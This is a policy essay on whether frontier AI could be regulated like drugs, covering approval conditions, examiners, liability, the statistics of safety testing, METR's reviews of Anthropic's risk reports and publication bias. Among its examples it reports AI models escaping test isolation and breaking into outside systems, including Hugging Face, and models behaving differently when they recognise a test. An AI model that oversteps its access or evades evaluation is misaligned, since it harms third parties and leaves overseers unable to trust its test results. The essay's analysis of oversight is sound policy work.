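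Regulators could also require continuous testing, so that they wouldn't have to decide when a changed model counts as a new version. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) reported in October that Cantwell's six principles include continuous independent testing. This would catch changes that a single review before release would miss. Officials would still have to decide which result was bad enough to interrupt a service that millions of people were already using.

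### Can a regulator find the firms?

Drug companies are easy to find because developing a medicine is expensive and a company has to claim its invention publicly to get a patent. The FDA also deals with a single "sponsor" for each drug, the company that prepares the application, even if another company discovered the compound.

Frontier developers are easy to find too, at least for now. Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that the main companies were well known and the rising cost of training might keep their number small. They expected regulation to make firms more visible, as it has with banks and drug makers, whose compliance departments keep records and deal with officials. But they also thought more efficient algorithms and cheap improvements to existing models might bring in many smaller organisations with fewer resources for compliance.

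Since then, legislators have begun to write definitions. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would provide for federal oversight of both development and deployment. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. "Large" developers, which have $50 million in revenue and have spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, would have further duties. Anthropic's proposal sets a lower compute threshold and a higher revenue threshold. The two would treat some companies near the thresholds differently, but both would cover the leading developers.

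Companies that build on someone else's model are harder to regulate. They may decide how to monitor users and which safeguards to apply, and these decisions can matter as much as the model. Yet they often lack the developer's expertise, money and confidential information about the model. The FDA's practice of dealing with one sponsor could help. A law could make the seller of an AI medical adviser responsible for the whole product, but it would also have to require the model's developer to hand over the test results the seller needs.

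### Do regulators know what to measure?

Many drugs strain the liver. Researchers know how to detect the damage and estimate its likelihood, and they know its consequences, which can include a transplant or death. A branch of cancer medicine studies the harm that treatments do to the heart. Carpenter and Ezell describe the list of a drug's possible harms as manageable in practice, though it is endless in theory. Many of these harms occur often enough in trials for statisticians to count them.

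AI falls furthest short on this condition. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that AI poses a worse problem, because nobody may yet have imagined some of its harms. They also cite what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible.

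Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, can miss dangers because testers mostly look for what they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis without including a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to behave better in tests than in use. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. They say a regulator should consider how people would respond to a danger as well as how bad it could get.

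Developers and governments have worked on evaluating frontier models since 2024, but their institutions have developed faster than the measurements they need. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites developers' work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates models before deployment, and with Britain's AI Security Institute. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's framework, observed in June that the field still lacked agreed evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors.

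### Can anyone outside see the tests?

In a mathematical model of approval regulation that Carpenter and Michael Ting published in 2007, the firm starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but everyone sees every experiment. Real drug trials come fairly close to this, because the FDA, hospitals and review boards all know about them, and outside scientists and statisticians often help design them.

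Even so, the FDA does not see everything. Some important trials go unreported, and companies are slow to do the post-approval studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further study.

An AI developer can test a model on its own computers in an afternoon without anyone outside knowing. It can then change the prompts, test again and publish the more flattering result. Carpenter and Ezell found developers' disclosures inconsistent and incomplete, and thought that some internal tests might leave no detailed record at all. They describe several ways in which a regulator could go wrong:

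- It knows about the developer but sees only some of its tests.
- It has full information about the original model but never sees a modified version.
- It sees every test, but the tests miss dangerous behaviour.
- It does not know that the developer exists.

Better access would solve only some of these. An official who watched every test would still be misled if the tests were poor.

The federal rules that Carpenter and Ezell had in mind no longer exist. The government has overturned Executive Order 14110, which *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier development. States have partly filled the gap, and by August 2026 three had passed laws on developers' safety frameworks, according to the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The White House also has a voluntary review of models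 before release, but when five senators demanded answers about it, the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner (2026) described its standards for judging risk as opaque. An approval regime needs openness from the regulator as well as the developer, because developers cannot prepare for a test without knowing its standards.

### Can anyone see the development?

A secret medicine is hard to sell because insurers generally pay only for products on their lists and drug enforcement agencies pursue illegal manufacturers. Some products escape these controls, such as dietary supplements that people take for their health, but they are at the edges of the market.

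Training a frontier model is also hard to hide, because it takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies that supply computing power could reveal training runs that a developer had not reported. This would work best for detecting the largest runs, and less well for detecting modifications to an existing model or work by a laboratory in a country that did not cooperate.

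Carpenter and Ezell's last condition is an industry that makes the other conditions possible. The FDA oversees a manageable number of companies and has help from doctors, who decide what to prescribe, and from courts, which hear patients' claims. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may work only where a few large firms dominate, though they say nobody has proved it. Frontier AI has such firms, but the AI Now group pointed out that it has no second check like the one doctors provide.

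### Where the gate should stand

A drug that fails in development usually stays on the shelf, where it harms nobody, but an unreleased AI model can still do damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with safeguards reduced to see everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

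Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in. Requiring it before internal deployment might not have either, if developers could test models before applying, because the models escaped during the sort of evaluation that an approval law would require.

Drug law has a remedy for this, the clinical hold, which stops a trial that is too dangerous for its volunteers. People who call for "an FDA for AI" seldom mention it. The AI counterpart would be rules for dangerous tests, covering how a developer isolates the model, who watches it, which safeguards staff may switch off and when they must stop the test. The case for such rules is in one respect stronger than in medicine, because people who join a drug trial have agreed to take part and Hugging Face had not.

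A law that applied only at release would also give developers a reason to keep their best models internal. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under such a law, a company could do that for years without seeking approval, while the model wrote its software and carried out its research. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

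Several groups want the government to step in earlier. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. ControlAI, another campaign group, proposes a three-tiered licensing system to ensure that models pose no risk before, during and after development. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, certain later modifications or running the data centres where developers train and store models.

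Each position has a drawback. Data centres are easy to find, but officials can learn little from a building about how dangerous the models inside it are. Before training, they would have only the developer's forecasts. Before internal deployment, they would have a model to test, but the law would have to define internal deployment, since an engineer who asks a new model a single question is already using it. The law could base the definition on what the model can reach, and require approval before a developer gives it passwords to company systems, connects it to the internet or leaves it to work unattended. The incidents of 2026 make this the most useful point for the main approval, with containment rules for earlier tests. A separate check at release would still be necessary, because the public will use a model in ways that the staff did not.

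### Aircraft, banks and reactors

Other regulators have dealt with products that change, dangers that are hard to quantify and firms that are reluctant to be monitored. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research as "security-critical" sectors, meaning those that pose extreme risks to national security.

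Aviation law allows for products that change. To make a major change to a certified design, a company must get an amended or supplemental certificate from the FAA. A prototype needs an experimental certificate before its test flights, so the FAA supervises testing too. If a fault appears later, the agency can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to fix or shut down a model that runs on the developer's servers, but this wouldn't work for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

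But a series of amendments can hide a large change. Boeing got the 737 MAX certified as a new version of a 1960s design, and the FAA left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Aviation also has better measurements. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and compare the result with their calculations, but nobody can yet do the same for a model's tendency to deceive its operators. The FAA model, which Amodei prefers to the FDA's, therefore helps with updates and recalls but doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is measuring such tendencies.

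Bank supervisors oversee the whole firm rather than approve each product. A bank's loans and investments change every day, and no regulator could approve each of them. American banks report hundreds or thousands of figures every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, by Carpenter and Ezell's count. Some examiners work full time at a single large bank. An examiner stationed at an AI developer could watch the tests, see how staff used unreleased models and follow a model through every update. Regulators would then have much less need to determine exactly when one version ended and the next began.

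AI regulators could use financial regulators' systems as well as their methods. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange developers' confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

Supervising a firm does not guarantee that regulators will act in time. Supervisors found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Bank examiners also depend on measures such as a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses. AI examiners would have no comparable number and would have to rely more on judgement. The government would also have to compete for qualified examiners with the companies it inspected.

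Nuclear and biological safety rules avoid part of the measurement problem. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far an accident could spread harm. Laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels, each with its own precautions. In both cases, officials base the required protection on how bad an accident could be, so they don't need to know its exact probability. This approach suits AI, where nobody can calculate the odds, but a regulator would still have to decide which level a model belongs in. That is harder than classifying a nuclear facility, because inspectors can weigh plutonium, while the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

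*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, combines the nuclear and banking approaches. It names no author, so readers cannot compare its recommendations with the proposer's interests. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test it against real incidents. Each level would have its own required safeguards.

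Teams of federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards during development. The proposal limits their role to national security, so they would have no say in content moderation or business decisions. It also sets stricter rules for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, including independent testing before deployment and civil penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

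The proposal deals well with internal deployment and hidden tests, but it does not spell out whether an examiner who found poor safeguards on a civilian model could stop its training or release. The penalties it describes are for defence contractors. Without a veto, the scheme would be close supervision rather than approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. The six-month deadline also looks optimistic if, as Khan observed, the field has no agreed measures for loss of control.

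### Private regulators and insurers

Governments may struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a solution in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could take away their licences.

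Competition could also push standards down, since developers might shop around for a lenient regulator, as Anthropic fears they would for an evaluator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before 2008, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for the ratings. Assigning regulators to developers, as Anthropic proposes for evaluators, would work here too, but it would remove much of the competition. The government would also need to know whether the private regulators were achieving its outcomes, and it lacks the measurements to tell for catastrophic risks. Private regulators could ease a staff shortage, but officials would still have to define what is safe enough.

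Liability does not require officials to judge a model in advance. If the law also made developers carry insurance, insurers would have a reason to inspect them and charge careless ones more. This works well when harm is fairly common and a company can afford to pay for it. Insurers can price hurricane cover because they have records of past storms and models of future ones. They have no such record of AI catastrophes, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the developer before it had paid its victims. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, reactor operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a major accident, but the law caps what they owe.

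A related idea, a duty of care, can apply before anyone is hurt. Senators were considering one in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a flexible standard would go out of date more slowly than a list of tests, but officials and courts would have to work out what was reasonable in a field with few settled practices.

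A government can combine these models. Carpenter and Ezell stress that approval regulation already coexists with liability and other rules in many industries. For frontier AI, resident examiners seem the most valuable addition, because their work does not depend on a fixed product and they can see what happens before release. They would use hazard levels to decide which precautions to demand, and a power to halt internal deployment or release would make companies take them seriously. Liability could then cover the more ordinary harms that examiners had no time for.

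### Building the missing conditions

Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for effective approval regulation might not yet exist. The main obstacles they saw were that rigorous tests and restrictions are hard to enforce and that there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They said it would be premature to assume that nobody could overcome these obstacles, but they did not argue that every system of AI regulation should end in approval.

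The case for patience comes from the history of drug regulation. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act gave officials no veto over new medicines. Pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials developed alongside the law over most of a century, and the FDA's own experience contributed to the science. That experience made accelerated approval possible, which lets the FDA approve some drugs based on early signs that they are likely to work. AI regulators might look for similar early signs of danger. But researchers can trust such signs only after checking them against real outcomes, and there have fortunately been almost no AI catastrophes to check them against.

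In the meantime, lighter rules such as registration and reporting would help officials learn how to define a model, recognise a useful test and find developers who do not comply. Countries can also learn from one another. European drug rules were once weaker than American ones but moved towards the American approach, even though many people expect competition between countries to lower standards. Carpenter's earlier draft suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make experiments less risky.

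Carpenter and Ezell raise the main objection to this themselves. The most severe harms could create conditions that are hard to escape, and regulators would have no chance to apply what they had learned. After the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, by contrast, inspectors could still collect the remaining bottles and Congress could change the law.

This objection is a reason to start with measures that do not depend on a mature science of AI risk, such as protecting weights from theft and keeping dangerous tests off the open internet. RAND reviewed seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that they aim to make companies adopt common security standards. Federal agencies oversee some of these regimes, and industry consortia oversee others. A government could require similar precautions from frontier developers now, and put examiners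 inside the companies to check them, while researchers work out what developers should have to prove about a model before releasing it.

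## What could testing before release prove?

A clinical trial can show that a drug caused an improvement in a particular group of patients. Tests of a frontier model can show that it can do something dangerous or that a safeguard fails, but they can rarely show that the model is safe. A regulator relying on today's tests could therefore refuse a model with more confidence than it could approve one.

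### What a drug trial establishes

Suppose a company believes its drug prevents heart attacks in people with high blood pressure. It recruits 1,000 of them, and a computer randomly assigns half to the drug and half to a placebo. Over the next three years, 100 people in the placebo group have a heart attack, compared with 75 in the drug group. An ineffective drug would do at least that well by luck about 2% of the time, so the trial would just pass the FDA's usual 2.5% threshold.

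The company can conclude that the drug caused the difference because patients were assigned to the groups at random. If doctors had chosen who took it, they might have favoured healthier patients. Random assignment tends to spread such differences evenly between the groups, even those nobody thought to measure, and statisticians can calculate how much imbalance is likely to remain by chance. Without the control group, nobody could tell from 75 heart attacks among 500 people whether the drug worked.

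The company also has to name its main measure of success, called the endpoint, before it sees the results. If it could report the best of 20 unrelated outcomes afterwards, a useless drug would have about a 40% chance of passing.

Finally, the trial tests a defined use, meaning a certain dose for a certain condition in certain kinds of patient. It would not show that the drug works in children or has no rare side effects.

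### What evaluators can learn about a model

Capability tests give a model tasks and record which ones it completes. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the non-profit METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions. METR had hoped to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough. It concluded, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

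A capability test needs no control group, because completing a task usually proves that a model can do it. Failure is weaker evidence, since the same model might succeed with better instructions or tools. A pass can also mislead if the model saw the answer during training. METR drew much of its best-known benchmark from a collection of tasks called HCAST. About 34% of HCAST's tasks, or 64, have public solutions, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, but it is unclear how many of these are among the 97 HCAST tasks in the benchmark. For a safety regulator, overestimating a model's capability in this way is less dangerous than underestimating it.

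In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, specialists try to get past a model's safeguards. If they succeed, they have proved that it can be done. If they fail, how much that proves depends on their skill, their time and the access the developer gave them. Tests can also reveal a danger nobody was looking for. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

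Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, come closest to clinical trials. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare how they do on harmless stand-in tasks. Replying to a critic, Amodei cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as one reason for Anthropic's strong biological safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

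These studies can have random assignment, a control group and an endpoint chosen in advance, but AI developers have less reason than drug companies to make them large and careful. A drug company wants its trial to find a difference between the groups, while an AI developer would prefer to find none, and small, careless trials often miss real differences. For example, if 5% of volunteers can complete a dangerous task without the model and 15% can with it, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each group, they would probably miss it.

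A regulator should therefore not accept "no significant difference" as proof of safety. It could instead make the developer rule out an increase above a stated size. In 2008, the FDA similarly asked makers of new type 2 diabetes drugs to show before approval that their products did not raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes by more than 80%, after allowing for chance. An AI law would need an equivalent figure, so someone would have to decide how much extra help for a would-be attacker is too much.

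Developers also test their safeguards. For example, they send dangerous requests to a classifier, a program that screens conversations, and count how many get through. A good score shows that the classifier works when it is running, but not that it is running everywhere it should be. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to a commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company retroactively raised its estimate of one kind of chemical and biological risk.

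Isolating a test from real systems is also a safeguard. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it, so the models could reach the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, was discovered only after staff gathered records to share with METR in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A test record without incidents is weak evidence unless someone has checked the transcripts thoroughly.

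Developers combine these kinds of evidence in a written safety argument, sometimes called a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains one about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as a sudden change in a model's abilities or tendencies as developers make it larger.

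One of the eight claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports it with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, the way it trained these particular models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are largely independent, but they offer much less support for it if several rest on the same mistaken assumption.

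### The rule of three

Suppose that a model passes every safety test it takes. Statisticians have a simple formula, the rule of three, for how much that proves.

If the model fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, it will pass *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

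(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the tests would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

| Independent tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
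|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. A thousand failures a day would be a nuisance if they were rude answers, but a disaster if they were useful instructions for making a nerve agent.

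The same arithmetic applies to drugs. A Phase 3 trial with 3,000 patients and no cases of liver failure cannot rule out a rate as high as one in 1,000. If the drug caused liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there would be about a 74% chance that no one in the trial had it. The FDA accepts this uncertainty because it monitors drugs after approval, and because a rare side effect usually harms patients one at a time.

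For AI, the formula gives too low an upper bound, because the tests are seldom independent. A team might think of 100 ways to ask for something dangerous and write each in 30 wordings, making 3,000 prompts. If the wordings of each request nearly always succeed or fail together, the team learns about as much as it would from 100 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what will happen after release. But people who want to misuse a model keep trying, learn from each refusal and share what works. If a safeguard failed once in every 1,000 attempts, even an attacker who learned nothing would have a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once in 5,000. And once somebody posts a working method online, others can use it until the developer blocks it, so an average failure rate from before release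 no longer describes the danger. Most diseases don't adapt to a drug this way, though bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics.

The conditions a model is used in change after release, even without an attacker. Customers give the model new tools, use it in languages the testers didn't try and leave it working for longer than the testers did. Developers also update models after approval. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. The patients who later take a drug are often older and sicker than those in the trial, but their bodies differ, so they seldom all react badly at once. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a single flaw can appear in thousands of copies on the same day.

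### What would "effective" mean?

The FDA approves chemotherapy that makes people very ill because trials show that it can extend their lives. It would not approve a hay fever drug with the same side effects. The FDA accepts more risk when the company has proved more benefit.

The developer of a frontier model has no single benefit to prove, because the same model might translate a letter, repair a program, tutor a child and explain a blood test. The developer could prove a specific claim, for instance that the model helps programmers produce more working code, by randomly assigning programmers to work with or without it and comparing their output. That trial would leave the other uses untested. A regulator could ask for trials of the ten most common uses, but it would have no agreed way to combine the results, and customers would soon find uses that the trials didn't cover.

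Sales are a poor substitute for this evidence. Millions of people pay for AI models, which suggests they find them useful, but diabetics also paid for Banbar, a weed extract that did not treat their disease.

A model's benefits and risks also fall on different people. A cancer patient who accepts a dangerous treatment hopes to gain from it, but when a model helps one customer write software and another attack a hospital, the hospital's patients never agreed to the risk. Sometimes the benefit and the danger come from the same ability. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of software vulnerabilities, a skill that is valuable both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. The net effect depends partly on who gets access first.

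A regulator could require proof of safety alone, as American drug law did before 1962, and so avoid measuring benefits. But it would still have to judge them when deciding how much risk to allow. A regulator that expected AI to cure cancer would allow more risk than one that thought AI had no value, which would allow none and approve nothing.

Comparing a new model with those already on sale would be easier. If criminals can already get the same help from an older model, releasing the new one may add little danger. But small increases in danger could add up, as with the 510(k) route for medical devices, without the regulator deciding whether the total is too high.

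A fixed limit seems best for the most severe dangers, because almost no ordinary benefit would justify a substantial chance of mass deaths. Agencies could weigh benefits against lesser harms one application at a time, since each application has a stated purpose. No current evaluation would let a regulator weigh the total benefits of a general-purpose model against its total harms.

### Measurements that stand in for harm

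Tumour shrinkage, which can earn a cancer drug accelerated approval, is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that takes the place of a more important outcome. For diabetes drugs, regulators may use A1C, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over about three months. Carpenter and Ezell write that in some areas of medicine, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on the basis of surrogates.

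A surrogate can improve while patients do worse. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with many such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. A large American trial that began in the 1980s then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. A trial that measured only heartbeats would have missed this harm.

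Most measurements of AI risk are surrogates. A regulator cares whether a model will escape its developer's control or help someone cause an epidemic, but evaluators measure its knowledge of virology, how often it refuses dangerous requests or how well it completes long software tasks. One of the most widely quoted measures, METR's "time horizon", is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. The figure grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR introduced it in 2025.

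One of the main researchers behind the measure warned in a METR note (2026) that people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. In particular, a time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish some ten-hour tasks in minutes and fail at others however long it runs. The score is useful for following a trend, but nobody has established what time horizon makes a model dangerous.

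Researchers could check these surrogates against lesser harms, though not against AI catastrophes. For example, they could see whether models that break out of test environments more often also take more unauthorised actions once deployed, or whether a classifier's test score predicts the amount of misuse that investigators later find. A test that failed to predict even these events would be a poor basis for a licence, though predicting them would still leave some doubt about much rarer and more serious events.

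### What METR found when it checked

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the most revealing evidence on the quality of evaluations. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that the company had proved it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's safety argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of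 the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was also much more limited than an FDA review. They described it as relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, whereas the FDA's specialists see the trial data and can send inspectors to the trial sites. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions while the company reviewed their text.

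METR's earlier reviews had reached similar verdicts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited, but thought some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the tests for misalignment were. Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which would make a good result less reassuring.

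In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research before it could automate all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

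METR had far more access for a later study of AI research at Anthropic, but the answer was still uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other experts cannot easily check the conclusion.

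These reviews show how much the case for safety has depended on models being unable to do serious damage. That argument gets weaker with each generation, and it is also getting harder to test. METR could not find the limit of Mythos 5's abilities with its 38 tasks, and Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. The reviews cover only Anthropic, which has given outsiders unusual access, so they don't show that its models are more dangerous than its rivals'.

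### The case for testing anyway

Tests can help a regulator even if they don't prove a product safe. The animal tests that Massengill skipped would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous, even though such tests cannot prove a medicine safe in every patient. Small tests can catch common failures but may miss rare ones. If a model misbehaves in a fifth of runs, as Mythos 5 did in the British evaluation, ten runs have about a 90% chance of exposing the problem. If all 43 of the institute's runs had been clean, it could have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%.

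An approval law could use this difference by requiring developers to run every established test for known dangers, forbidding release if a model failed, and treating a pass as permission to continue cautiously. A developer could offer a new model to a limited group, look closely for failures and then expand access, much as a drug company moves through trial phases. Monitored use would test the model far more times than any laboratory could, and under more realistic conditions, but it would expose some people to any dangers the tests had missed.

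Requiring tests may also improve them. After the 1962 amendments, the FDA used the new standard of proof to re-examine medicines it had allowed onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had completed action on 3,443 products and found 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. Without a legal duty to produce evidence, the makers had little reason to find out whether their medicines worked.

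Scientists, however, were developing trial methods well before Congress required evidence from trials. British researchers ran a randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in the 1940s. Carpenter and Ezell note that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, strongly influenced the FDA's idea of testing in phases. Regulation gave companies a reason to pay for these methods and made them routine.

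Some methods of testing AI are ready for the same treatment. A regulator could require large randomised uplift studies and make developers register their endpoints and number of attempts beforehand, so that they could not run a test repeatedly and keep the best result. It could also keep some test questions secret so that models could not learn the answers in training. Tests for hidden misalignment are less mature. If a law set a pass mark for them now, developers would learn to reach it before anyone knew whether it had much to do with safety.

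## Should developers have to report their evaluation results?

A developer that tests a model privately can choose which results to share. Drug companies once had much the same freedom over what doctors read, and researchers have measured how the companies used it.

### What the medical journals left out

A company that wants a drug approved has to give the FDA the results of all its Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, including the failures. Companies used to be able to publish only the results they liked. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs at the FDA, used the agency's files to find out what was missing from the journals. In a study published in 2008, he and his colleagues listed 74 placebo-controlled trials of 12 antidepressants, with more than 12,000 patients. They then searched for articles on each trial and contacted the companies.

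According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of many such cases, the FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, and 11 of the 14 that were published gave the impression of success. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the figure in the FDA's files was 51%.

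Including the missing results reduced the drugs' measured benefits by different amounts, though it did not prove the drugs useless. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the measured benefit was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% smaller for nefazodone. The journals would have misled doctors who used them to choose between the two drugs.

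Some journal articles presented failed trials as successes. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to Turner's 74, found ten negative trials that looked positive in print. The articles left out unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary measure as the main one. Companies have to tell the FDA in advance which trials they will rely on and what each will measure, so the researchers could detect changes that readers could not have detected from the articles.

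### Registration and the 2007 law

Trial registration gives the public some of the same protection. Before enrolling patients, researchers record the trial's main measure and planned size in a public database. Anyone can later check whether a result is missing or the measure has changed. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required registration before enrolment as a condition of publication, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains.

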